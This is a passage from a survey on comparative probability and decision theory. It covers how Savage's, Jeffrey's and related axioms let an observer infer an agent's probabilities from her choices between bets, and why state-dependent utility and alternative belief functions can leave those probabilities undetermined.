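A signed measure is additive like a probability but can take negative values. Mackenzie proves that if such a ranking on a sigma-algebra satisfies the other three axioms, has no atoms and satisfies a two-sided version of monotone continuity, then exactly one signed measure with largest absolute value 1 agrees with it, and this measure is countably additive. In the example, it assigns +1 to a miss and −1 to a bullseye. The ranking does not reveal the size of the change, because an agent who had lowered the figure only from 77% to 76%, without otherwise changing her beliefs about where the arrow would land, would rank the securities identically. The observer may also mistake what the agent learned, because the ranking is the same as if she had learned that the arrow missed, although she learned only that the archer was drunk.

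### Conditions compared

The table assumes the four basic axioms except where a condition replaces them.

| Condition | Event space | What exists | What is unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite cancellation | Finite | Agreeing measure | Nothing, unless there are enough independent ties |
| n equally likely pieces for every n | Event algebra | Almost agreeing measure | The almost agreeing measure |
| Fineness | Event algebra | Almost agreeing measure | The almost agreeing measure |
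| Fineness and tightness | Event algebra | Agreeing measure | The agreeing measure |
| Monotone continuity, no atoms | Sigma-algebra | Countably additive agreeing measure | The agreeing measure |
| Monotone continuity, unlikely atoms | Sigma-algebra | Countably additive agreeing measure | The agreeing measure |
| Monotone continuity, third-order atom-swarming | Sigma-algebra | Countably additive agreeing measure | The agreeing measure |
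| Chew and Sagi's exchangeability axioms | Event algebra | Solvable agreeing measure | The agreeing measure |
| Kopylov's restricted Savage axioms | Mosaic | Probability on the mosaic only | That probability |
| Suppes and Zanotti's axioms for sums | Event algebra, extended to sums | Agreeing measure | One measure for each extension |
| Two-sided monotone continuity, no atoms, no non-negativity | Sigma-algebra | Countably additive signed measure | The signed measure, up to scale |

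## Reading likelihood comparisons off choices between bets

All the results so far start from an agent's ranking of events by likelihood. An observer who sees only the agent's choices must first infer that ranking. Savage's method is to offer the agent bets with the same prize on different events and see which bet the agent prefers.

### Revealed likelihood

An act is an option described by the outcome it gives in each state, and a bet is an act with two outcomes. A bet on A gives the better outcome, b, if A occurs and the worse outcome, w, if it doesn't. If an agent likes a bet on A at least as much as a bet on B with the same b and w, she reveals that she judges A at least as likely as B.

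Suppose a commuter can choose one of two free bets. One pays £100 if it rains tomorrow, and the other pays £100 if her train is late. If she prefers the bet on rain, an observer infers that she considers rain more likely than a late train. It doesn't matter how much she values £100 or how she feels about risk, since the bets differ only in the event that wins the money. If the second bet paid £150, she might choose it while still thinking rain more likely. The observer must also be right about whether she wants the prize. If it were a night at an opera she would hate, she would choose the bet on the event she thought less likely.

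Each choice gives only a comparison. To find a numerical probability for rain, the observer can offer choices between the rain ticket and tickets on the sectors of a spinner, then count sectors as described earlier.

### Savage's axioms

This method yields an orderly ranking only if the agent's choices fit together. Savage's axioms restrict her preferences among all acts, not just bets. They use the idea of a constant act, which gives the same outcome in every state, and they count an event as null if she never minds what an act gives in it. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, list the axioms in a compact form. In words, the first six are:

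1. Ordering (P1). Of any two acts, the agent likes at least one at least as much as the other, and her preferences are transitive.
2. The sure-thing principle (P2). If two acts give the same outcomes outside an event E, her preference between them depends only on what they give within E.
3. Outcomes ranked alike in every state (P3). Suppose two acts agree outside a non-null event E, and within E one gives x and the other y. She prefers the first exactly when she prefers x for certain to y for certain.
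4. Independence from the prize (P4). If she would rather stake one prize on A than on B, she would rather stake any other prize on A too.
5. Non-triviality (P5). She prefers some outcome for certain to some other.
6. Small-event continuity (P6). If she prefers act f to act g, then for any outcome x one can cut S into finitely many pieces so small that she still prefers f after either act is changed to give x throughout any one piece.

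An agent who would rather bet one dollar on A than on B, but two dollars on B than on A, violates P4, and an observer can't infer a stable comparison from her choices. Whether an agent violates P3 can depend on how one describes the outcomes. For example, "having an umbrella" is better than "having sunglasses" if it rains and worse if the sun shines. Describing the outcomes as "staying dry" and "being able to see" can restore P3, but this has a drawback, discussed below.

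The four likelihood axioms follow from the first five of Savage's.

1. Order. P1 ranks all the bets with a given pair of prizes, and P4 makes the ranking the same for every pair.
2. Additivity. An urn contains red, black and yellow marbles. A bet on red and a bet on black both lose if the marble is yellow. If both are changed to win on yellow, they become bets on red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow. The two bets agree on yellow before and after the change, so by P2 the agent's preference stays the same. The argument works for any A and B that are disjoint from C.
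3. Non-negativity. A bet on A and a bet on ∅ differ only within A, where the first gives b and the second gives w. If A is non-null, P3 makes the first better. If A is null, the agent is indifferent. So A is at least as likely as ∅, and the null events are exactly those she ranks equal to ∅.
4. Non-triviality. Take b and w from P5. A bet on S gives b for certain and a bet on ∅ gives w for certain, so S ≻ ∅.

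If there are only two outcomes, every act is a bet, and P1 to P5 are equivalent to the four likelihood axioms. They therefore allow the five-state ranking of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, which no probability fits. P6 rules out that ranking. Suppose the agent judges B more likely than A, and so prefers the bet on B to the bet on A. By P6, S can be divided into pieces such that she still prefers the bet on B if the bet on A is changed to win on any one of the pieces as well. The changed bet is a bet on the union of A and that piece, so this is Savage's small-event condition. That condition is equivalent to fineness and tightness together, so exactly one probability agrees with the revealed ranking.

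P6 requires more than this, because x can be any outcome. Suppose someone prefers a penny to nothing but would refuse the penny if it came with any chance of death, however small. She violates P6 because of how she values outcomes, even though her comparisons between events may be both fine and tight.

### What the theorem determines

Savage's theorem concerns acts with finitely many outcomes. The expected utility of such an act is the sum, over its outcomes, of the outcome's utility times the probability that the act gives it. If the events form a sigma-algebra and preferences satisfy P1 to P6, there are a probability P and a utility function u such that the agent likes act f at least as much as act g exactly when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's. P is unique, and u is unique up to multiplying all utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each.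 A seventh axiom, P7, extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

P is unique only if we require each outcome's utility to be the same in every state. If we allow the £100 to be worth more to the commuter when her train is late, other probabilities can fit the same preferences.

The proof first derives the probability from bets alone, then uses it to measure utility. For example, winning nothing can have utility 0 and winning £100 utility 1. If the agent then likes £40 for certain exactly as much as a bet that wins £100 with probability 0.6, £40 has utility 0.6.

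The philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" introduced the idea of deriving beliefs from preferences, works in the opposite order. He begins with a proposition p that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake. If she is indifferent between a bet that gives her a good prize if p is true and a bad one if it is false, and the same bet with the prizes swapped, she must believe p to degree 1/2. Ramsey then uses bets on p to compare differences in value. If "α if p, δ otherwise" is as good as "β if p, γ otherwise", then α is better than β by as much as γ is better than δ. He constructs a utility scale from such comparisons and uses it to measure other beliefs. If a prize with utility 3 for certain is as good as a prize with utility 10 if it rains and 0 otherwise, the agent's credence in rain is 3/10.

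Ramsey's method needs finely graded outcomes, whereas Savage's needs finely graded events. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* treats these requirements as about equally demanding. But Ramsey's last step assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Savage's way of finding P doesn't, so it can still be used for agents who violate expected utility theory.

### Impossible outcomes and too many events

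Savage also assumes, without listing it as an axiom, that for every outcome there is an act that produces it in every state. Gaifman and Liu illustrate the difficulty with Savage's own example. John is making an omelette with five good eggs already in a bowl, and he can break a sixth egg, which may be rotten, into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. A good six-egg omelette is possible only if the sixth egg is good, but the assumption requires an act that produces one even when that egg is rotten. John must imagine this miracle and also rank it among his ordinary options. Similarly, a traveller would have to rank "arriving by plane" on a day when the airline has cancelled the flight.

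A defender of Savage could describe outcomes more abstractly, such as amounts of enjoyment, which John could receive whatever the state of the egg. But then the observer would need to know how much John enjoys each result before inferring his utilities from his choices.

Gaifman and Liu answer that most of these constant acts are unnecessary. Two constant acts, one better than the other, are enough to determine P, because every bet can use the same two outcomes. Peter Fishburn had already noted this. Gaifman and Liu add a way to measure the utility of any outcome that some act gives in a non-null event, using only the states in which the outcome can occur.

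Suppose the traveller gives the flight a probability of 0.8 of running, and the two constant outcomes, £100 and nothing, have utilities 1 and 0. If the traveller likes the option of arriving by plane if the flight runs and getting nothing otherwise as much as a bet that wins £100 with probability 0.4, then 0.8 times the utility of arriving by plane must equal 0.4, so that utility is 0.5. The traveller doesn't have to consider what it would be like to arrive on a cancelled flight.

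This result covers only acts with finitely many outcomes, a restriction Savage had considered and rejected. He granted that rounding the length of a human life to the nearest microsecond would leave finitely many possible lengths, but he thought the same reasoning would make infinite sets irrelevant to all of applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that his theory is meant as a foundation for subjective probability, not as a piece of applied mathematics, so it need only handle choices among finitely many options with finitely many outcomes. This reply is convincing for beliefs, since the bets that reveal them have just two outcomes each.

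Assuming that the events form a sigma-algebra raises a separate problem, because Savage's axioms then require at least as many events as there are real numbers. An event algebra is enough to determine P, as Wakker's theorem implied. Gaifman and Liu show that it is also enough to measure utilities, because every non-null event has parts whose probabilities come as close as one likes to any given fraction of its own.

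Countably many events can therefore be enough. Gaifman and Liu start from a finite space whose ranking agrees with some probability and split its states again and again until the small-event condition holds. They can do this so that no event has probability 1/2, 1/3 or any other fraction 1/n. So the condition doesn't guarantee that S can be divided into two or more equally likely pieces.

Even so, the agent must rank infinitely many events. John's problem has only two states, and his choice among the three acts narrows the range of his possible probabilities for a good egg but doesn't determine a single value. Splitting the two states further would reveal his credence only if John himself made the additional comparisons.

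### Agents who don't maximise expected utility

The economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choices that violates the sure-thing principle without any obvious fault in the agent's beliefs. One can present his options as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
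| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Some people prefer A to B, because A's outcome is certain, but prefer D to C. A and B give the same outcome on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other tickets, C gives the same outcomes as A, and D the same as B. P2 therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. People who choose A and D violate P2, so Savage's theorem doesn't apply to them, even though they may well consider all 100 tickets equally likely. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* adds that they presumably use these probabilities to decide that A is better than B.

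The derivation of additivity used P2 only for bets, whereas Allais's options involve three outcomes, so one can weaken P2 without giving up the probability. In *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, Machina and Schmeidler (1992) derived a unique probability from preferences without assuming or implying expected utility. They call an agent probabilistically sophisticated if she judges acts only by the probability they give each outcome, and respects stochastic dominance. One act stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a probability of something at least that good. She can otherwise trade off risk against reward however she likes, so she may choose both A and D.

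Machina and Schmeidler drop P2 and strengthen P4 instead. Let E and F be disjoint events, and take two acts that give the same prizes outside them. The first act gives the better of two prizes on E and the worse on F, and the second swaps them. An agent who prefers the first act must keep that preference whichever pair of prizes is used and whatever both acts give outside E and F. Additivity still follows. In the urn, an agent who prefers a bet on red to a bet on black must keep that preference when both bets also win on yellow. Choosing A and D doesn't violate the stronger axiom, because the axiom only concerns swapping two prizes between two events. Ellsberg's choices, which a later section discusses, do violate it.

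But people don't always respect stochastic dominance. *Better Foundations* describes an experiment by Birnbaum and Navarrete in which subjects chose between two lotteries. The first gave a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. The second gave a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96. Most subjects chose the second, although the first has a better chance of paying at least $14 (95% against 90%), the same chance of paying at least $90, and a better chance of paying $96. People may also be unable to compare some options, such as a career as a doctor and one as a rock star, or two complicated investment portfolios.

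*Better Foundations* allows for all of this by restricting only the preferences between bets, plus their comparison with getting either prize for certain. Its six axioms correspond closely to what the theory of comparative likelihood needs:

| Condition on likelihood | Savage's axioms | Axioms about bets only |
|---|---|---|
| Order | P1 and P4 | The agent ranks all bets with the same two prizes, and the ranking doesn't depend on the prizes |
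| Additivity | P2 | Adding a disjoint winning event to two bets doesn't change which is better |
| Non-negativity | P2 and P3 | A bet is no better than its better prize for certain, and no worse than its worse prize for certain |
| Non-triviality | P5 | Some outcome is better than another |
| Fineness and tightness | P6 | The small-event condition, stated for bets |

If the events form a sigma-algebra, these axioms guarantee that exactly one finitely additive probability agrees with the revealed ranking. The axioms allow the agent to choose A and D, to violate stochastic dominance, or to make no comparisons involving options that aren't bets. She needs to rank only two outcomes, one better than the other.

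The weaker axioms also allow for useful advice about maximising expected utility. If an agent has a probability only when she already maximises expected utility, it is pointless to tell her to maximise expected utility relative to it. *Better Foundations* gives the example of Ann, who would rather win a dollar on a red marble than on a black one. She then has to choose between two bets that both pay $2 on yellow. The first also pays $1 on red, and the second also pays $1 on black. The axioms allow Ann to choose the second. But her preference between the simple bets shows that she thinks red is more likely than black, so an adviser can point out that the first is better given her own judgement.

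The advice assumes that Ann's simple bets reflect her beliefs and that her more complicated choice is a mistake. This is reasonable if the complicated choice merely confused her. It is less reasonable if she ignores the supposed probability in almost everything except bets, because then it is doubtful that the number describes what she believes. The axioms are compatible with both cases, so they can't settle which one is Ann's.

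Some agents violate even these axioms. A gambler who enjoys the thrill may prefer a bet on a prize to having the prize for certain. One could count the thrill as part of the outcome, but *Better Foundations* warns that redescribing outcomes so freely could make the rules of rational choice trivial. A monk who is indifferent between all outcomes may have beliefs, but no bet can reveal them. *Better Foundations* therefore suggests that the comparisons are psychologically real and that preferences only measure them, while the numerical probability is just a way to represent them. On this view, an agent with too few events to satisfy the small-event condition lacks a unique numerical probability but still has beliefs.

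### Choices open to dominance

Such an agent may satisfy all the other axioms and still have comparisons that no probability fits. Icard (2016), in *Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability*, gives a practical argument against having such comparisons. He proves that an agent's preferred acts leave her systematically open to dominance if and only if no probability, or set of probabilities, can represent her comparisons. Dominance here means that she ends up with less than she could have had, whichever state is true.

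The four gambles based on the ranking of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, described earlier, also work as exchanges. The agent starts with a £1 ticket on each of the four less likely events, and is willing to pay a small fee to exchange each ticket for one on the event she ranks above it. After all four exchanges, her new tickets together pay as much as the old ones in every state, so she has paid the fees and gained nothing. By Scott's theorem, a similar series of exchanges exists for every ranking of the events in a finite space that satisfies the four likelihood axioms but has no agreeing measure.

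If a probability agrees with her ranking, every exchange she strictly prefers raises her expected winnings. As long as no fee is larger than the increase from its exchange, she can't end up with less in every state.

Two older arguments inspired Icard's: the money pump, which exploits cyclical preferences, and the Dutch book, which exploits incoherent numerical odds. The agent with the five-state ranking has transitive preferences and hasn't quoted any odds, so neither argument applies to her directly. The exchanges in Icard's argument require only her likelihood comparisons.

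But they require her to treat each exchange as if she held no other tickets. After three exchanges, her tickets may already pay different amounts in different states, so the fourth is not a choice between two simple bets. The sure-thing principle doesn't require her to accept it either, because that principle covers changes to payoffs in states where two acts agree, and the tickets she already holds may also pay in states where the two new ones differ. If she considers all her tickets before each exchange, she can refuse the last one and keep her money. The threat of loss is therefore strongest for an agent who lets her comparisons decide each choice separately. An observer who infers her comparisons from a series of bets assumes that she does this.

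## How one set of preferences can fit several probabilities

The probability in Savage's theorem is unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state, and an observer can't check this condition by watching the agent choose.

### Utilities that vary with the state

Suppose a commuter is indifferent between winning £100 if it rains tomorrow and winning £100 if it stays dry, and likewise for every other prize. Savage's method gives rain a probability of 0.5. But she might think rain is four times as likely as dry weather and also care four times as much about money on a dry day, when she can spend it on an outing. Her choices would be the same, because the two differences cancel out.

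Let u be the utility function that Savage's theorem gives her. An act that yields x if it rains and y if it stays dry has expected utility 0.5u(x) + 0.5u(y). If we change the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, and multiply her utilities by 0.625 if it rains and by 2.5 if it stays dry, the expected utility becomes 0.8 × 0.625u(x) + 0.2 × 2.5u(y), which is the same number. This holds for every x and y, so both descriptions rank all acts in the same order. In the second description her utility is state-dependent, meaning that the value of an outcome varies with the state in which she receives it.

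In general, if p and q both give every state a positive probability, then for any state s and outcome x:

p(s)u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)]u(x)

One can therefore replace p with q and make up for it by multiplying the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s). Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, points out that q can be any probability that gives every state a positive number. So an observer who knew all the commuter's preferences could ascribe to her any probability of rain strictly between 0 and 1. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives a version for infinitely many states, which weights the states by any bounded, positive function, rescales the result so that the total probability is 1, and divides the utilities by the same function.

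This is consistent with the theorems about unique agreeing measures. If the commuter's bets satisfy Savage's small-event condition, exactly one probability agrees with the ranking the observer infers from them. But that ranking may not be her ranking of events by likelihood. On the second description, she considers rain more likely than dry weather but is indifferent between bets on the two.

Further axioms about preferences can't remove the doubt, because both descriptions fit the same preferences, and any axiom those preferences satisfy is compatible with both. This includes P3 and P4, which many authors describe as requiring state-independent utility. Karni concludes that Savage's probability is unique only given the convention that an act with the same outcome in every state also has the same utility in every state.

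Baccelli illustrates the convention with two currencies, following a 1990 paper by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. Suppose a trader values money in proportion to its amount. A dollar will be worth £1 if the government falls and £2 if it survives. She is indifferent between winning £100 if it falls and £100 if it survives, so an observer who assumes that pounds keep their value gives each event a probability of 1/2. But she is also indifferent between winning $200 if it falls and $100 if it survives, since either prize would be worth £200. An observer who assumes that dollars keep their value gives the fall a probability of 1/3. Her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms in either currency, and both observers predict her choices correctly.

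### Mr Smith's bets

Savage's axioms exclude some kinds of state-dependent utility. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) examines a case from a letter Aumann wrote to Savage. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon, so she wants to know how likely he thinks it is to succeed, and a decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets.

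Suppose he would become more cautious if she died, so that the utility of £x is x if she lives but √x if she dies. He gives success and failure a probability of 1/2 each. Let A be an event with probability 0.1 that can occur only if the operation succeeds. With a prize of £100, a bet on A has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and a bet on failure has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. With a prize of £9, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 1.5. He therefore prefers the bet on A when the prize is £100 and the bet on failure when it is £9, which violates P4.

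Suppose instead that her death would turn him into an ascetic who prefers less money to more, and that he gives success a probability of 2/3. He would still prefer a larger sum for certain to a smaller one, but he would prefer a bet on the impossible event to a bet on failure. Together, these preferences violate P3. In both cases the observer can at least tell that something has gone wrong.

If Mr Smith would simply care half as much about money after her death, his preferences satisfy all the axioms. But if his true probability for success is 1/2, his bets will suggest 2/3. Baccelli also describes a political expert who believes that a candidate will win an election, but who loathes him so much that she wouldn't care about money if he won. His victory therefore counts as a null event, and an observer would conclude that she was certain he would lose.

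Ramsey first infers a belief of degree 1/2 from an agent's indifference to swapping the prizes in a bet, and this step is open to the same objection. Her indifference also fits a belief of degree 1/3 if the prizes matter twice as much to her when the proposition she bets on is true. Baccelli argues that Ramsey, like Savage, must assume that utility is state-independent.

### Attempts to identify the probability

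One remedy is to ask the agent to rank imaginary lotteries as well as real options. These lotteries have stated odds, and each outcome combines a state and a prize. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, use both rankings to derive probability and utility together, without restricting how preferences in one state relate to those in another.

Suppose an observer asks the commuter to imagine various probabilities of rain and say which one would make her indifferent between getting £100 if it rains and £100 if it stays dry. If she answers 0.8, money must matter four times as much to her on a dry day as on a rainy one. She is also indifferent between the two bets in real life, so her own probability for rain must be 0.8.

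These lotteries can't actually be offered to her, because nobody can make rain part of a prize, so the observer has to rely on what she says she would prefer. Baccelli argued in 2015 that any complete solution must extend preferences beyond choices in some way like this.

Whether the probability is unique depends on the details of the imaginary comparisons. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind proposed a related system in 1983 that depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability. According to *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, this system doesn't give a unique probability, whereas Karni and Schmeidler's earlier one does. But even when the agent's preferences look state-independent, that unique probability may differ from the one that Anscombe and Aumann's theorem gives. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler instead accept that many probabilities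 fit the agent's preferences and give an economic reason for selecting one.

Another remedy uses only choices, but requires an agent who can influence which state occurs, a situation economists call moral hazard. Suppose someone believes that illness and health each have a probability of 0.5 if she ignores her diet, and that illness has a probability of 0.2 if she keeps to it. To turn the first pair of probabilities into (0.8, 0.2), we multiply the probability of illness by 1.6 and that of health by 0.4. The same multipliers turn (0.2, 0.8) into (0.32, 0.32), which doesn't add up to 1. We could fix this only by rescaling her utilities by different factors for different acts. If we rule that out, both multipliers must be 1, so her probabilities are unique.

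Baccelli proves that this works whenever the agent's acts give rise to as many linearly independent probability distributions as there are states. He credits the main idea to Drèze, who published it in 1961. The proof assumes that the agent's influence is equally burdensome however she uses it, and that the utility of an outcome may depend on the state but not on the act.

Karni's 2008 theory also lets actions affect probabilities, and adds information the agent may receive beforehand, such as the result of a cholesterol test. Its central idea is a constant-utility bet, whose payoff for each effect exactly offsets how good or bad that effect is. Insurance that left someone as well off after a heart attack as without one would be such a bet. While she holds it, she doesn't care how likely a heart attack is, so the strength of her preference for skipping her diet doesn't depend on the test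 result. An observer can look for this pattern in her choices to find a constant-utility bet, then use the bet to put her utilities on a common scale and work out her probabilities.

Neither of these methods would help with the commuter, who can't influence the weather. Baccelli argues in his 2019 paper that influence isn't necessary, because some agents who violate expected utility theory also evaluate different acts with different probabilities, for example by using whichever probability makes each act look worst. The same mathematics can then identify their beliefs, but it can't identify those of an agent who maximises expected utility with a single probability, as in Savage's theory.

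Karni argues that it matters which probability an observer picks, even if all of them predict the same choices now, because their predictions may differ once the agent learns something new. For example, an insurer who ascribes the wrong probabilities to a customer may misjudge her preferences after she receives new information. He might then offer her a policy that she is willing to buy but that gives her no incentive to take the care he expects.

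### Preferences over propositions

Richard Jeffrey's theory, set out in *The Logic of Decision*, avoids constant acts. His agent ranks propositions, including propositions about what she will do. To prefer A to B is, roughly, to prefer the news that A is true to the news that B is true. The propositions form an atomless algebra, which means that every proposition except the impossible one divides into two more specific possibilities. For instance, "it rains tomorrow" divides into "it rains and I take an umbrella" and "it rains and I don't", and each of these divides further.

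Each possible proposition X has a probability p(X) and a desirability V(X). If X and Y are incompatible, the desirability of "X or Y" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

V(X or Y) = [p(X)V(X) + p(Y)V(Y)] / [p(X) + p(Y)]

Bolker's *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) states theorems on the existence of such probabilities and desirabilities and on how far they are unique. *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978) bases the theory on Bolker's result about functions that resemble one measure divided by another. That result also explains why the probability isn't unique.

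1. Let W(X) = p(X)V(X). By the averaging rule, W is additive, since W(X or Y) = W(X) + W(Y) for incompatible propositions. Desirability is W divided by p.
2. Any two combinations of p and W are also additive. Let p′ = cW + dp and W′ = aW + bp, where a, b, c and d are fixed numbers.
3. Let V′ = W′/p′. Then p′ and V′ satisfy the averaging rule too, and substituting p(X)V(X) for W(X) gives

p′(X) = p(X)(cV(X) + d)

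V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

The new pair fits the same preferences if it meets three conditions, where S is the proposition that is certainly true:

- ad − bc > 0, so that V′ ranks propositions in the same order as V.
- cV(X) + d > 0 for every possible X, so that no probability becomes negative.
- cV(S) + d = 1, so that p′(S) = 1.

Suppose p(A) = 0.5, V(A) = 1 and V(not-A) = −1, so that V(S) = 0. With a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5, the formulas give:

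| Proposition | p | V | p′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| not-A | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second condition holds as long as every proposition in the algebra has a desirability above −2. In that case, an observer who knows all the agent's preferences can't tell whether she considers A and not-A equally likely or considers A three times as likely as not-A.

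Her preferences do reveal some comparisons of probability. The multiplier cV(X) + d depends only on how desirable X is, so equally desirable propositions keep the same relative probabilities. Suppose X and Y are equally desirable and incompatible, and a third proposition Z is incompatible with both and better or worse than they are. Then X and Y are equally likely exactly when the agent is indifferent between "X or Z" and "Y or Z". The remaining uncertainty is about how the probability of good news compares with that of bad news.

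The range of probabilities that fit the preferences depends on the limits of desirability. With V(S) kept at 0, d equals 1. If desirabilities come arbitrarily close to −4 and 4 without reaching them, c can be anything from −1/4 to 1/4, and p′(A) can be anything from 0.375 to 0.625. If the limits are −100 and 100, p′(A) must lie between 0.495 and 0.505. If desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, any c other than 0 makes some probability negative, so p is the only probability that fits. If only one limit is removed, the probability is still not unique, because small values of c with the right sign still work.

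Unbounded desirability is a strong assumption to make for the sake of a unique probability. It requires that, for any level of desirability, some propositions are better and others are worse, but a person may have no preferences so extreme. It also contrasts with Savage's theory, whose full set of axioms implies that utility is bounded.

*The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) interprets the lack of uniqueness in Jeffrey's theory as a formal statement of the wider problem that an agent's behaviour doesn't settle which beliefs and desires to attribute to them. It looks for a solution in the agent's attitudes to conditional information.

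James Joyce's 1999 theory instead adds comparative beliefs to the data. In the example, a single comparison is enough if the agent judges A exactly as likely as not-A, because p′(A) must then be 0.5, so c must be 0 and p′ = p. A strict comparison would only narrow the range. Joyce assumes much more than one comparison, and *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* notes that his conditions on comparative belief guarantee a unique probability whatever the agent's preferences are. The uniqueness in his theory therefore comes from results about rankings of events. His approach would also settle the commuter's case, but the observer would have to learn her comparative beliefs from something other than her bets.

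### Belief functions that aren't probabilities

Even when only one probability fits an agent's preferences, other kinds of belief function may fit them too. In 2000 Lyle Zynda gave an example in which a function that isn't a probability, combined with a different decision rule, yields the same preferences as expected utility. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* develops his example and adds several more.

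Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.3, and an act has utility 10 if it rains and 2 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. Multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1 gives Zynda-style beliefs, which run from 1 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1. The agent's belief in rain is then 3.7, and her belief in no rain is 7.3. Her decision rule is to multiply each utility by the corresponding belief, subtract the utility, and add up the results. The act's value is (37 − 10) + (14.6 − 2) = 39.6, which is nine times its expected utility. The same is true of every other act, so she ranks acts in the same order as expected utility would.

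The table shows how several belief functions evaluate this act. All of them produce the same ranking of acts.

| Belief function | Rain | No rain | Decision rule | Value of the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.3 | 0.7 | Expected utility | 4.4 |
| 10p | 3 | 7 | Expected utility | 44 |
| 9p + 1 | 3.7 | 7.3 | Multiply, subtract the utility, add | 39.6 |
| 10 to the power p | 2.0 | 5.0 | Raise each belief to the power of the utility, multiply | About 25,000 |
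| p squared | 0.09 | 0.49 | Start from the worst utility, add each gain weighted by the square root of the belief in getting it | 4.4 |

These alternatives weaken a well-known argument for probabilism, the view that a rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability. The argument starts from the claim that rational preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, then infers that the agent's credences are given by the probability in his theorem. But the proof is restricted to probabilities from the start, as Michael Titelbaum points out in a passage quoted in *The Qualitative Grounds*. It shows that only one probability fits the preferences, and leaves open whether something other than a probability also fits them. Meacham and Weisberg raised a similar point in 2011.

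One reply is that an observer should prefer the simplest description of someone's preferences, which is a probability combined with expected utility. Simplicity is a good reason to use p instead of 9p + 1, just as convenience is a good reason to choose a unit of length. It is a weaker reason to believe that utility is state-independent, because the simplest description of the political expert represents her as certain that the candidate will lose, when she expects him to win. Karni considers it "not good scholarship" to impose substantive restrictions for the sake of mathematical elegance.

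A better reply to Zynda is that p and 9p + 1 may describe the same beliefs, as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Alan Hájek objected that probabilism concerns functions that satisfy the standard axioms, and 9p + 1 doesn't satisfy them. *Realism and Representations* answers that credences are features of a person's mind, not numerical functions. Probabilism requires only that some probability function represent them accurately, even if other functions do too.

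This reply covers more or fewer of the alternatives depending on what one takes credences to be. A realist who thinks there is only one correct number for each credence rejects every alternative to p. *Realism and Representations* defends a more permissive realism, on which the first four rows of the table are equivalent, but the last row and the state-dependent descriptions represent different states of mind. A constructivist, who thinks a probability merely summarises preferences, regards all these descriptions as equivalent.

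The last row is the hardest for a realist to exclude. In a world with two states, an agent may give rain a credence of 0.7 and dry weather 0.3, but weight a 70% chance as 60% and a 30% chance as 40%. She makes the same choices as an expected utility maximiser who gives rain a probability of 0.6. Asking which event she thinks more likely doesn't help, since rain is more likely on both descriptions. A fine and tight ranking of events would help a little, because any alternative credences that preserved the ranking would then violate additivity.

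Elliott is a realist about comparative confidence, and *The Qualitative Grounds* uses it as a second source of evidence alongside preferences. He assumes that an agent's preferences between bets on any two events match her confidence in them, whereas Savage defines confidence by betting. This excludes an agent who thinks one event more likely than another but is indifferent between bets on them. Elliott shows that preferences can carry information that comparisons of confidence lack. If an agent is indifferent about giving up one unit of utility on E to gain three units on not-E, she must be three times as confident in E as in not-E. In a two-state space, this fixes p(E) at 3/4, whereas ranking E above not-E fits any probability between 1/2 and 1.

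That calculation assumes the expected utility rule. Elliott proves that, under this rule, the belief function must be additive, and that it is unique up to a scale factor if only one probability fits the preferences. The agent who distorts chances uses a different rule, so Elliott needs some other reason to exclude her.

Interpretivists hold that an agent believes whatever the best overall interpretation of her would attribute to her. If choices were the only evidence, an interpretivist might accept that nothing determines whether the commuter's probability for rain is 0.5 or 0.8. This is harder to accept for Mr Smith, whose wife wants to know his medical opinion, not just a number that predicts his bets. But an interpretation can also draw on what he says and the evidence he has seen. If he knows that the operation usually succeeds, and expects to lose interest in money if his wife dies,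 his reluctance to bet on failure is poor evidence that he is certain of success.

The economist Robert Nau goes further, holding that true probabilities are primitive and that only unsubstantiated verbal reports reveal them. But people may say things they wouldn't act on, which is one reason economists prefer bets. The decision theorist could combine reports and bets by asking Mr Smith for his opinion, then offering him bets on the same operation for patients he has never met. If he judges his wife's chances to be the same as theirs, those bets reveal his opinion of her chances without depending on how he would feel about money after her death.

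## When a set of probabilities is needed

Several probabilities may fit an agent's choices, either because the observer has seen too few choices or because the agent has no single probability. The resulting set reflects the observer's limited evidence in the first case and the agent's own credences in the second.

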